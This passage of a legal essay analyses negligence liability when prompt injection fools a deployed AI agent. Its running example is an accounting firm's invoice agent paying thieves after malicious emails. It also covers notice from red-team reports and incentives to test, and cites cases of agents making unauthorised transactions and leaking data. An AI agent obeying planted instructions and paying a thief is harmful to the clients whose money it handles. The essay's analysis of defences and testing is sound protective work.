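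The answer changes if attacks become more common. With 200 malicious emails a year instead of 20, the probability of a theft is nearly 10%, and the expected loss without precautions is close to $100,000. Using the agent with no limit would then be worse than not using it. With the limit, the expected loss is about $5,000 a year, and confirming the smaller payments is now worth $3,000 if it stops 90% of the thefts.

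The true probability is hard to estimate because the test results vary so much, but a claimant may not need a good estimate. The limit costs $1,500 and reduces the possible loss by $950,000, so it is worth having whenever the yearly chance of a theft exceeds about 0.16%. Even if the firm's assumed risk were six times too high, omitting the limit would still be careless.

#### Payment limits

The limit has to cover the day's total, since a thief facing a limit of $50,000 per payment could try to make 20 payments. The bank's or the firm's ordinary payment software should enforce it. An instruction to the agent never to pay more than $50,000 is just more text for the model to read, and a successful attack may override it. David C recommends fixed safeguards of this kind, which constrain what the system can do whatever the model produces, rather than relying only on trying to keep malicious text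 away from the model.

#### Human approval

OpenAI has some evidence on having agents ask a person for approval before acting. It tested agents in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and easily confused records, but no outside attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without a policy on when to ask for approval, and in 7.4% with one. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

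The remaining failures are a reason not to let the agent decide when to ask for approval. If the payment software releases money only after a person approves, a manipulated agent cannot skip that step. But an employee who approves hundreds of payments a day may stop reading them, and a good fake invoice can fool a careful reader. Calling a known number to confirm new bank details is likely to work better than asking someone to click "approve" on every payment.

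#### Separating untrusted text

A third option is to prevent the part of the system that reads strangers' messages from spending money. David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads something from a person, its powers should drop to that person's. Someone who emails the accounting firm has no right to order a payment, so an agent reading that email should not be able to make one.

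That is awkward for an invoice agent, whose job is to act on email from outsiders. One solution is to have a model with no access to money extract the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. Ordinary software then checks these against a list of approved suppliers and their existing bank accounts. A thief could still get the model to report a false amount, but he could not add his own account to the list. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published more elaborate designs in 2025. These may be more practical for a software supplier that can spread the cost over thousands of customers than for one accounting firm, so the failure to build such a system may be stronger evidence of carelessness by the software supplier than by the firm.

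### Security guidance as evidence of custom

Courts often consider industry practice and published guidance when they decide what reasonable care required. This evidence is not conclusive, because a deployer may have been careless despite following the guidance or may have had a good reason to depart from it.

The main guidance on prompt injection is fairly consistent. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, ranks it first among the risks for applications built on language models. OWASP recommends giving the model only the access it needs, requiring human approval for high-risk actions, and keeping outside content separate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) noted in its 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning that existing defences do not give full protection, and suggested that designers assume an attack is possible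 wherever a model reads untrusted material. David C tied his advice to a baseline AI security standard from ETSI, a European standards body. He wants the people responsible for the risk, not just programmers, to understand that some of it will remain whatever product they buy.

None of this guidance binds a private accounting firm, and most of it is meant for security specialists. The firm could say that it had never heard of OWASP. The client would answer that a firm that lets software spend clients' money should consult someone familiar with OWASP's guidance.

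The guidance also weakens a defence that deployers might raise, that they bought a product to block prompt injection. David C tells readers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" the attack. He explains that filters for known malicious phrases offer poor protection because an attacker can rephrase a message in endless ways. A firm that bought a filter and then gave its agent unlimited access to the client's account would have spent money on security but done little to limit the loss. If the seller promised complete protection, however, the firm might have a claim against the seller.

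Other advice concerns what to do after deployment. Millendorf advises companies to test a model in their own setting and plan how they would respond to an attack. David C recommends recording what the agent reads and does, since an attacker may need several attempts and the failed ones can reveal him. These records could also help the firm meet Texas's deadline for describing an unknown criminal, but they would count against the firm if they contained a month of failed attacks that nobody had looked at.

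### When everyone has the same weakness

A deployer can argue that it is unfair to blame it for a defect that it did not create and cannot remove, and that every language model on the market shares. The law does not treat every dangerous product as defective. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* recognises "unavoidably unsafe" products and gives the early rabies vaccine as an example. The vaccine could cause serious harm, but the disease was fatal, so selling the vaccine with a proper warning was justified. That rule concerns sellers of products, but a deployer could apply the same reasoning and say that a useful agent is worth some danger that nobody knows how to remove.

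secureagentics objects that developers sell technology with a known flaw they cannot fix, disclaim liability in their terms and leave the customer with the risk. In a January 2026 report on AI agents, the ICO accepted that making end users responsible will not always work, and suggested that suppliers may eventually have to build in strong controls before release. secureagentics expects any such change to be slow. The complaint is a good reason for the developer to bear part of the loss, but it is a weak defence for the firm against a client whose money it had agreed to look after.

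The client's best reply is that the firm's mistake was to give an easily fooled agent unlimited power to make payments. Accountants have never cured human gullibility either, so they limit what one clerk can spend and require a second signature for large sums. A firm that removed these controls when it replaced the clerk with an agent cannot blame the result on the state of AI research. secureagentics similarly advises assuming that an attack will work, checking whether the agent can send email, reach important data or move money, and limiting those powers.

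Showing that competitors were equally careless is a weak defense for a deployer. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm. Judge Hand, who later wrote *Carroll Towing*, held the owners liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Daily payment limits are older and better known now than radios were then, so a deployer has less excuse for omitting them.

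The client's argument is stronger for the invoice agent, because the firm could easily have limited the agent's power and kept most of its usefulness. The deployer's argument is more persuasive when the product can't work without the dangerous power. Suppose the firm used an agent to answer clients' questions by reading their files and incoming email. The agent would need access to private information, strangers' messages and a way to reply. A limit on payments would not prevent it from leaking a client's tax return, and approving every reply by hand would remove much of the benefit.

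David C says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. A court might be reluctant to go that far, since judges rarely find people careless merely for engaging in a common and useful activity. But the formula can lead to the same conclusion when the possible loss is large enough. An agent that might reveal clients' appointment times is probably worth having, but it may not be if it can also access the address of a client hiding from a violent former husband.

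## When does a red-team report count as notice?

The accounting firm could have looked up how often prompt injection works on the model inside its agent. Whether the published figures count against the firm depends on whether it had notice, meaning that the law treats it as having known of the danger. Some of the best evidence of notice comes from red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. A red-team report may cover every language model on the market or only one company's payment agent, and it may have reached the managing partner or only an unmonitored mailbox.

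The basic rules on notice are settled, and courts developed them largely in cases about falls, unsafe buildings and faulty products. No court appears to have applied them to a red-team report on an AI system, so any view of how much such a report would prove relies on analogy to those cases.

### Actual notice, constructive notice and wilful blindness

A company has actual notice of a danger if it knew of it, and constructive notice if it should have known. Section 12 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* further distinguishes "reason to know" from "should know." People have reason to know a fact if they hold information from which a reasonable person would infer it. They should know a fact if a reasonable person in their position would have found it out, which may require investigating. If the firm's agent had already tried to pay two strangers, the firm had reason to know that outsiders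 could manipulate the agent. If nobody had ever tested the agent, the firm had no such information, but a court could still hold that it should have known of the weakness, provided that a reasonable firm would have run a test.

General knowledge of a danger is often not enough to count as notice. In *Gordon v. American Museum of Natural History* (1986), a man fell on the museum's front steps and blamed his fall on a piece of waxed paper. New York's highest court rejected his claim because no evidence showed how long the paper had been there. For constructive notice, the court said, a defect must be visible and have existed long enough for staff to find and remove it. The museum's general awareness that people drop litter did not meet that test. A deployer could similarly argue that general research on prompt injection did not give it notice. The comparison is imperfect because a model's tendency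 to follow planted instructions, unlike litter, is there from the first day. New York courts also accept that an owner who knows a danger keeps recurring in one place can have constructive notice of each recurrence.

Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. In that patent case, a Hong Kong company copied a French rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court treated this as equivalent to knowledge. A negligence claimant seldom needs the doctrine, because showing that the defendant should have known is enough. It is more useful where a claimant has to prove something worse than carelessness. An executive who cancels a red-team exercise because he expects the attacks to succeed and wants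 no written result comes close to wilful blindness. Cancelling it to save money does not, though it may well be negligent.

### Ranking the warnings

The table ranks warnings by how much they would usually prove against a deployer, from least to most. The ranking is a rule of thumb, and a precise warning near the top can matter more than a vague one further down.

| Warning | What it covers | The deployer's likely answer |
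|---|---|---|
| General research | Language models as a class | It did not mention this product |
| Developer's system card | One model in the developer's tests | The finished agent has other safeguards |
| Supplier's advisory | The product the deployer uses | It did not apply to these settings |
| Outside researcher's report | The deployer's own system | Staff tried the attack and it failed |
| Deployer's own test | The deployer's own system and settings | Staff were already dealing with it |

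General research makes it hard for anyone to call prompt injection unforeseeable. In the Equifax case, Judge Thrash let the negligence claims continue largely because of general warnings. But a newspaper article about chatbots does little to show what a particular firm should have done about its invoice agent.

A system card is more specific because it reports results for a named model, but not every customer will see it. A court might expect a bank with a security department to read the card, while a small accounting firm may not know which model its invoice software uses. But when a developer offers its own model to the public, the card records the developer's own tests, so it moves from near the top of the table to the bottom.

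A supplier's advisory is about the product itself and often recommends a precaution, so a jury can ask whether the deployer took it. A warning's content matters more than its label. A line in the terms of service saying that AI can make mistakes is hardly better notice than general research, even though the supplier wrote it and the deployer clicked to accept it.

An outside researcher may have broken into the deployer's own system, as Blue41 did when it demonstrated its two-cent attack on bunq's assistant. But the researcher may also be mistaken or hoping for a fee, and attacks on a language model are harder to check than attacks on ordinary software. Suppose a researcher sends the accounting firm a message that makes its agent pay a false invoice one time in twenty. An employee tries it three times, sees nothing wrong and closes the report. Three tries would miss this attack about 86% of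 the time (0.95³). The employee would have needed 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, assuming the tries were independent. If the researcher had stated the success rate, the firm would struggle to defend stopping at three.

The deployer's own failed test is the hardest report to explain away, provided that it tested for the kind of harm that later occurred. Getting the agent to write something rude does not show that it would pay a thief. A failure is also weaker evidence once the deployer has switched to a new model, and a clean result may be worthless after a rewrite like the one in which Bankr lost its safeguard.

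### Whose knowledge counts?

Under § 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a company has notice of what its employees and other representatives know, or have reason to know, if the information is material to their duties. The firm therefore has notice if the supplier's advisory reaches the partner in charge of payments, even if she tells nobody. It probably doesn't have notice if a trainee in the tax department hears about the attack from a friend. An outside IT contractor's knowledge could count if the firm had hired the contractor to look after the AI agent's security.

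Sometimes no single employee knows the whole risk. One may know that strangers can fool the agent, and another that it has no payment limit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a criminal case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court allowed the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been wary of adding up employees' knowledge, especially to prove intent. In a negligence case, the client could avoid this problem by arguing that a reasonable firm would have made sure the two employees spoke to each other.

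A developer's knowledge does not normally become the deployer's, because a company that sells access to a model isn't acting on the buyer's behalf. If OpenAI had found a serious flaw and kept quiet, the accounting firm would not have actual notice of it. The client would have to show that someone told the firm about the flaw or that the firm should have asked. If the developer owed the client a duty, the client could also sue the developer, whose own knowledge would then count.

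An AI system may itself record a warning. Suppose the agent's log shows that it labelled the thief's email a probable attack and then paid anyway. American agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so the label does not count as knowledge in the way an employee's suspicion would. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts use an AI system's predictions as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety design as a stand-in for the standard of care, to trace fault to the people behind it. They worry that a user who gave only a general instruction will otherwise escape liability, because the instruction is not evidence of specific knowledge or wilful blindness. The proposal seems to stretch the idea of foresight here, because a label that appeared two seconds before the payment gave nobody at the firm time to react. The label is better evidence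 that the firm should have had a way for such warnings to stop payments. Twenty similar labels over the previous month would be stronger evidence of notice, because someone could have read them.

### Companies accused of ignoring warnings

The FTC has brought several cases over security warnings that companies missed or neglected. HTC, a phone maker, had added a voice recorder to its Android phones that let any other app use the microphone, even one without permission. This is a confused deputy, the kind of flaw David C sees in AI agents, except that HTC could have fixed it with a few lines of code. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of HTC America Inc* (2013), put the number of affected phones at about 18.3 million. It charged, among other things, that HTC had no process for receiving and handling reports from outside researchers, which delayed its chance to fix the flaws. On that view,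 a company cannot improve its position by making itself hard to warn. HTC settled and agreed to an independent security assessment every other year for 20 years, according to Inside Privacy's *HTC America Settles FTC Charges It Failed to Secure Mobile Devices*.

The router maker ASUS received vulnerability reports from customers, researchers and the press. Denvil and Otto's *FTC Says Listen Up When Vulnerability Reports Come In* recounts the charges that followed. ASUS allegedly took four months to repair one flaw and another four to tell customers, took seven months to partly repair another, and did nothing about some others for more than two years. In February 2014, hackers got into over 12,900 customers' storage devices, according to the FTC. ASUS settled in 2016 and accepted 20 years of audits. Denvil and Otto acknowledge that sorting useful reports from noise is difficult, and pass on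 the FTC's suggestion of a dedicated public address for reports. A deployer that sets one up will find it harder to deny receiving a report sent there, but will also have a better chance of stopping the attack.

The case of Illuminate Education, which sells software to schools, is closer to a red-team report because the company had paid for the warning. In January 2020 a security contractor gave its network a grade of C and listed major weaknesses, including poor control over who could log in. In February 2021 the same contractor found that Illuminate still had not fixed that problem. In late December a hacker got in with the credentials of an employee who had left in April 2018, and took data on 10.1 million students. The FTC's *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc* describes the company as "on notice" from at least January 2020. It does not allege that the contractor had found those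 credentials, so the FTC was treating a warning about a type of weakness as notice of one instance. That seems right where the recommended repair, such as removing old accounts, would have fixed every instance. It would be harder to justify if the contractor had written only that security was poor.

Illuminate had also told a New York school district in 2020 that it repaired the weaknesses found in its risk assessments. The FTC gave final approval to a settlement on 5 June 2026, according to Alston & Bird, a law firm. HTC, ASUS and Illuminate all settled, so no court ruled on the allegations, and the FTC did not have to prove what a claimant would have to prove in a negligence case.

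Internal warnings can also lead to claims by investors. In 2020 it emerged that hackers had tampered with SolarWinds software and used it to reach government agencies and large companies. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its head of security. It accused them of praising the company's security in public while employees criticised it in private. One internal presentation from 2018 called the company's remote access arrangements "not very secure". In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case but kept a fraud claim about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC then dropped what remained "with prejudice", which prevents it from bringing the same claims again (*SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). It said the decision was discretionary and did not necessarily reflect its view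 of any other case.

SolarWinds was never found liable in the SEC's case, but the dismissal does not establish that internal warnings carry no legal risk. The 2024 ruling suggests that the risk is greatest for a company that has told the public the opposite. A deployer that advertises a payment agent as "secure" after its own red team has manipulated the agent into handing over money could face a fraud claim as well as a negligence claim.

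### How much does a risk assessment prove?

A company that described an attack in advance can hardly call it unforeseeable, as the Port Authority found with its 1985 report on the World Trade Center car park. This argument is strongest when the report named the method, the target and a practical precaution.

A routine list of risks is weaker evidence of notice. A large company's list may have 300 entries, from prompt injection to a burst pipe above the server room. If a jury treated each entry as a prediction, the most thorough company would seem to have foreseen far more than a company that wrote nothing down. Assessors may also have a reason to exaggerate, as when a consultant hopes to sell the remedy. An assessment that correctly identifies a danger may still conclude that the precaution isn't worth the money.

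A good test result can change that calculation, however. Return to the firm that expected a 1% chance each year of losing $1,000,000, and would not have been careless to reject a $12,000 rebuild that removed 80% of the risk, since the rebuild saved only $8,000. Suppose a red team then finds a style of email that fools the agent 30% of the time, and the firm can expect one such email every five years. The yearly chance of a theft from this attack alone is 6%, and the rebuild now saves about $48,000 if it is equally effective. A payment limit would still be cheaper, but the firm can no longer defend doing nothing. (These figures are invented too.)

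### What a jury gets to see

The client's lawyers would look for warnings during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant material. Federal judges can refuse requests that are out of proportion to the case. A million-dollar claim would justify a search of the firm's emails about its agent, but perhaps not of everything a developer had recorded about its model. The rule against hearsay rarely keeps a warning out of evidence. It excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that they are true, but the client can offer a researcher's email to prove that the firm received it.

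Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the facts discussed in them, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). If the agent paid a false invoice in a test, the firm cannot make that fact secret by telling its lawyer. The work-product doctrine separately protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

Capital One relied on the work-product doctrine to withhold a report on a breach that exposed data on 106 million applicants. The bank's outside lawyers had engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate, and customers who sued wanted the report. On 25 June 2020 a federal judge in Virginia upheld an order to hand it over, according to National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute* (2020). Under the test described by the law firm Willkie, the prospect of litigation must be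 the reason for the report, and the company must show that it would not have commissioned much the same report anyway. The bank could not show this because its lawyers had signed a new agreement with Mandiant but asked for the same work as in the bank's 2015 contract, according to *District Court Affirms Need to Turn Over Data Breach Report*. The bank had also given the report to many employees outside its legal department, and to auditors and regulators, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm’s Incident Response Report* (2020).

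Other courts can protect a report when litigation was a key reason for it but not the only one. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* cites *Experian* (2017) as an example. But a red-team report written before any attack has a weaker claim to protection than Capital One's, because companies normally test their products for business reasons and nobody is yet threatening to sue. Having a lawyer commission the test changes little unless the firm needs it for legal advice. If a deployer shows the jury the passages of a privileged report that make it look careful, it will probably have to disclose the rest.

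Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot prove negligence or a defect by showing that the company later took a measure that would have made the injury less likely. Otherwise companies might hesitate to repair anything while a lawsuit was possible. The claimant can still use the measure for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. Most states have a similar rule.

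Illuminate extended its threat-detection tools to the affected system only after the breach. In a federal negligence trial, Rule 407 would probably stop a student's lawyer from using that improvement to prove carelessness. It would not exclude the contractor's 2020 and 2021 assessments, because the rule does not cover warnings that came before the injury. Several federal appeals courts have held that an investigation after an accident is not a repair, so the jury may see an investigation's findings even if it doesn't hear what the company changed.

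Rule 407 can restrict evidence of a fix in one victim's claim but not in another's. If Bankr had tightened its agent's permissions after the theft from Grok's wallet, the rule would restrict evidence of that change in a claim about the theft. It would not restrict that evidence in a claim by someone who lost money two weeks later, because the change came before that person's loss.

### What notice changes

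Notice makes an attack foreseeable, helps prove breach and counts as awareness of the risk when a jury divides fault by percentage. In serious cases it can also expose a deployer to punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. States typically require malice or conscious indifference to other people's safety or rights, which is more than ordinary negligence, and many demand unusually clear proof. Courts normally set punitive damages separately for each defendant, so the attacker's share of the fault would not reduce the deployer's punitive damages.

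*Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003) shows how rejecting a cheap, specific recommendation can lead to punitive damages. In 1998 an exterminator found bedbugs in a Chicago motel and offered to spray every room for $500. The motel refused. Two years later bedbugs bit two guests, and a jury awarded each of them $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. A federal appeals court upheld the awards, although the Supreme Court had said months earlier that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The compensation was small, and the judges feared that without punitive damages the motel might profit from its misconduct.

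A deployer could distinguish the motel case because no third party's crime caused the bites. That distinction is decisive in Texas, where a statute generally prohibits punitive damages against one person because of another's crime, with exceptions such as crimes by the defendant's own employees. Elsewhere the question is open, and precise warnings do not guarantee a finding of recklessness. The jury in the World Trade Center case did not find the Port Authority reckless despite such warnings.

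The same report can help a deployer that acted on it. If the firm imposed a payment limit the day after a bad test result, the report shows why it chose that precaution and is strong evidence that the firm was not indifferent. A half-hearted response is riskier. A firm that blocked only the exact wording the red team had used would have shown that it understood the danger and could change the system, but it would have left the agent open to the same attack phrased differently.

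### The accounting firm's inbox

Suppose the theft happens on 1 September, and by then a partner at the accounting firm has read only a newspaper article about prompt injection. The client could prove that the danger was foreseeable but would have to rely on ordinary accounting practice to show what the firm should have done. The model's system card would add little unless the firm had a security specialist who should have read it.

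The client has a much stronger case if the supplier wrote to the firm in March that false invoices could fool the agent and recommended checking by telephone. If the message went to the partner who supervised the agent, the firm had actual notice and almost six months to act. If it went to an employee who had left, the firm could deny that anyone knew, but the client would reply that a reasonable firm keeps its contact details up to date with a supplier whose software spends clients' money.

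In June a researcher emails a working attack to the firm's general enquiries address, and a receptionist deletes the message as spam. The receptionist's duties probably don't include security, so the email may not count as actual notice. Her mistake would still support the argument the FTC made against HTC, that the firm had no sensible way to receive such reports. An accounting firm has a better excuse than a phone maker for not having a special address, but that wouldn't excuse ignoring a second email that names the agent and the client account.

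The report would hurt the firm most if the agent paid two false invoices out of ten in a July test and the managing partner then wrote a note rejecting telephone calls because they would annoy clients. That note would probably raise the firm's percentage of fault, and outside Texas the client might ask for punitive damages. If the partner had instead limited payments to $50,000 a day that afternoon, the thief could have taken at most $50,000 on 1 September, and the firm's own lawyer would want the jury to read the test report.

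## Does treating test results as notice discourage testing?

The managing partner who saw the agent fail the July test and rejected telephone calls would have been safer in court if the firm had never run the test. Companies that expect claimants to use test results against them may therefore decide not to test. Economic models show when this can happen, and New York's highest court has relied on a similar concern, but there is little direct evidence of how often it happens.

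### When not looking pays

Let A be what a deployer pays on average after a theft, B the yearly cost of any precautions it adopts because of a test, and k the yearly cost of testing. With 0 standing for no test and 1 for a test, not testing is cheaper for the deployer if:

$$p_0A_0 < p_1A_1 + B + k$$

Suppose the accounting firm again faces a 1% yearly chance of losing $1,000,000 of its client's money. A jury would give it 30% of the fault if it had not tested, and 60% if it had ignored a failed test. The firm would adopt a precaution only if a test persuaded it to. If it did so, it would have taken reasonable care and would owe nothing for a theft that still got through. The table shows the firm's expected yearly cost before the price of the test. (The figures are invented.)

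| What the firm does | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Does not test | $3,000 | $10,000 |
| Tests and ignores the result | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Tests and starts telephone calls | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Tests and sets a payment limit | $1,500 | $1,500 |

Under several liability, a firm that expects testing to lead it to make telephone calls saves at least $1,000 a year by not testing, although the calls would spare its client $9,000 in expected losses. The problem arises because a firm that doesn't test pays for only part of the harm. It disappears under joint and several liability, where the firm owes the whole loss whether or not it tests. It also disappears if the firm expects a cheap remedy, such as a payment limit, and the test costs less than $1,500.

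The table leaves out two other reasons for a firm not to test. Without a test report, the client may be unable to prove that the firm was careless at all, and punitive damages are less likely.

### The Port Authority's immunity

The jury that gave the Port Authority 68% of the fault for the World Trade Center bombing had seen the agency's internal security studies. In *Matter of World Trade Ctr. Bombing Litig* (September 2011), Judge Jones wrote for a 4–3 majority that governmental immunity protected the Port Authority. He treated security at the complex as police protection, because the Port Authority had its own police force and had to decide where to use it on a site with more than 130,000 workers and visitors a day. Immunity covers such decisions if officials exercised judgement, even if the outcome is terrible.

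The studies supported Jones's view that they had. The 1985 report that described a car bomb in the garage had also rated the risk as low. In 1991 a consultant who scored parts of the complex on a scale up to 350 gave the public concourse 350 and the garage 7. The Port Authority therefore concentrated on the concourse and the plaza above it. Jones thought holding it liable would "create a disincentive for governmental agencies to investigate these types of security threats".

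One injured man, Antonio Ruiz, lost an award of $824,100 because of the ruling. Insurance Journal's *Port Authority Cleared of Negligence Claims in ’93 WTC Bombing* (2011) reports that most of the other claims had already settled.

A private deployer cannot claim this immunity, though its lawyer could still offer the reasoning behind it as a policy argument. The facts of the case give that argument only modest support. The three judges who disagreed with Jones thought the Port Authority had acted as a commercial landlord and that the evidence was strong enough to hold it liable as one. They noted that private landlords in Los Angeles and Boston had commissioned similar studies in the same period. The operators of several other private complexes had restricted or ended public access to their underground car parks after expert warnings. These landlords investigated without immunity, though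 a few examples can't show how many others chose not to.

Jones also made a point that would help a deployer explain its test results to a jury. In the 1985 report, "vulnerability" meant how much damage an attack would do, and high vulnerability did not mean that an attack was likely. A red team's success rate likewise doesn't show how often criminals will try to manipulate the system.

### AI developers and the incentive to stay ignorant

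Ramakrishnan thinks the disincentive to test is especially troubling in the case of companies that develop the most advanced AI models. A company's test records can help claimants prove both that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. Makers of toxic substances have long faced the same disincentive. But regulators in many dangerous industries can require tests or punish companies that hide the results, and Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI. Society also depends heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own models, because they employ many of the relevant experts.

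Strict liability might solve the problem, since a company would bear the whole loss however much it knew and so would have reason to find out which precautions are worth taking. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) explains that Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, showed that strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information and take the right precautions. Under negligence, the result depends on the rule. It works well if courts hold companies to the precautions they would have taken after a sensible investigation, but may not if courts judge them only on what they happened to know.

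Ramakrishnan is less optimistic because strict liability makes evidence of causation even more dangerous to a company. Once a claimant proves that the model caused the harm, the company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. A developer might then prefer to let anyone download its model, since an online service would keep logs that could link the model to a crime. Evidence of fault could still increase an award, particularly through punitive damages.

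The two views differ mainly in their assumptions about whether victims can prove which company harmed them. Shavell's result holds only if companies pay for the harm they cause, which requires victims to identify them. The accounting firm's client knows whose agent sent the money, so strict liability would probably encourage the firm to test. A hospital attacked by someone using an unknown downloaded model can't identify the company that developed it, which is the situation that worries Ramakrishnan.

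Insurance can also discourage testing. Suppose half of all payment agents are easily fooled and would cost $18,000 a year to insure, while the other half would cost $2,000. If neither insurers nor firms can tell which agents are which, an untested firm pays the average of $10,000. A firm that tests gives up that certain price for an even chance of paying $2,000 or $18,000. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious firm may prefer not to know, even if the test is free, unless it expects the test to save enough through better precautions. They assume that insurance is competitively priced and that courts and insurers can observe how careful a firm was. An insurer could weaken the incentive to avoid testing by requiring a test before it offers cover.

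### Liability for failing to test

Constructive notice partly solves this problem, because it can reach a company that should have tested and did not. If the jury also gave the accounting firm 60% of the fault when it had not tested, not testing would cost the firm $6,000 a year in the table. Testing and then making telephone calls would be cheaper as long as the test cost less than $2,000. Jurors may be willing to blame an untested company this much. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, people blamed a company that had tested too little about as much as one that had ignored its test results, although the two stories also differed in other ways.

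Claimants suing AI developers have started to make this argument. Ramakrishnan cites complaints alleging that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week. In one of these cases, OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed. A company that skips tests to avoid creating evidence therefore gives up part of its defence.

But a missing test is harder to use as evidence than a failed one. The client must show that a reasonable firm would have tested, that the test would have revealed the weakness, and that the firm would have acted on the result. If the firm has since changed the agent's model, nobody can run the test under the original conditions. Courts sometimes relax the burden of proof in such cases. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if conduct is negligent because it makes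 a particular kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. The same reasoning would let a jury infer that the failure to test an AI system contributed to the harm. Ramakrishnan describes Calabresi's version as especially favourable to claimants, so other courts might require more proof.

Testing also has benefits unrelated to lawsuits. It can help a firm avoid losing a client because its agent paid a thief, and many business customers ask for security tests before they buy software. These benefits often outweigh the legal risk, particularly for a company that expects to fix what it finds.

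### What companies actually do

The best evidence that litigation changes behaviour comes from investigations of data breaches. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often direct the investigation and discourage investigators from writing down their findings or recommendations, partly so that claimants cannot obtain them. In one public case, Capital One put its lawyers in charge of the investigation and tried to withhold the report. This practice can leave the engineers who have to repair the system without a full account of what went wrong.

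This is fairly strong evidence that companies write less down when they fear a lawsuit. It is much weaker evidence that they test less, because the interviews mainly concerned investigations after an attack, when the company already had good reason to expect a claim. Interviews also can't show how common a practice is.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the rates at which attacks on their models succeed, even though a claimant could quote them, which is some evidence that treating test results as notice doesn't discourage testing. However, these companies choose most of what they publish, and a system card doesn't show which tests they decided not to run. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar AI deployers that faced different rules on the use of test results, and nobody appears to have done this.

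### Defences for companies that test

Texas has tried to encourage testing through its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including adversarial or red-team testing. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and its main prohibitions for private companies concern deliberate misconduct, such as developing AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. An accounting firm that carelessly trusted its agent would probably not have violated the Act. The defence also doesn't apply to negligence claims, so it doesn't weaken the client's claim and does very little to protect the firm.

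Colorado's 2024 AI act contained a more demanding defence. A company had to discover the violation through adversarial testing, internal review or feedback it had encouraged, cure it, and follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks. Requiring a cure is sensible, since a test protects nobody if the company doesn't act on the results. The act dealt with discrimination in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and left enforcement to the attorney general, so the defence offered no protection against a claim over stolen money. The legislature replaced the act in 2026, so the defence is more useful as a model for other states than as a guide to current Colorado law.

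Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity safe harbour statute gives a business a defence to tort claims over a data breach if it maintained a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as one of NIST's. These frameworks generally expect a business to look for weaknesses, so the statute indirectly rewards testing. However, a customer whose data leaked could lose the whole tort claim, although a contract claim might survive. The defence would not normally help the accounting firm if a thief took only money, because the statute concerns breaches of personal information. If the agent had leaked tax returns instead, the parties would probably argue over whether a firm that ignored a specific warning had followed its framework.

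Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, examines a broader exchange in which companies receive immunity from liability if they accept measures such as outside audits and disclosure. This would remove much of the legal reason not to test, but the accounting firm's client would have a claim only against a thief nobody can find. Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also considers no-fault compensation schemes for victims and suggests combining the approaches. A fund of this kind could pay the client while the firm kept its immunity. Legislators would still have to decide who pays into the fund, and a company that paid the same amount whatever its record would have little financial reason to fix the problems an audit found.

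### Protection for outside researchers

A deployer that chooses not to test its system may still hear about weaknesses from people outside the company. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for flaws in AI systems, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared system for sending reports to every company that may have the same flaw. Researchers need the protection because tricking an agent may break its terms of service, and the company could close their accounts or sue. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer-crime statute, but this doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

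This proposal protects the researcher and leaves the deployer fully liable to its victims. The client loses nothing and may gain evidence, since a report sent to several companies could put all of them on notice. A company might resist joining for that reason. Joining is easier to accept if researchers will find the flaw anyway, because the company can then at least learn about it before a criminal uses it.

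### Compulsory testing and disclosure

Legislators can also require companies to test or to publish what they find. These are separate duties, and *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows why requiring only disclosure can discourage testing.

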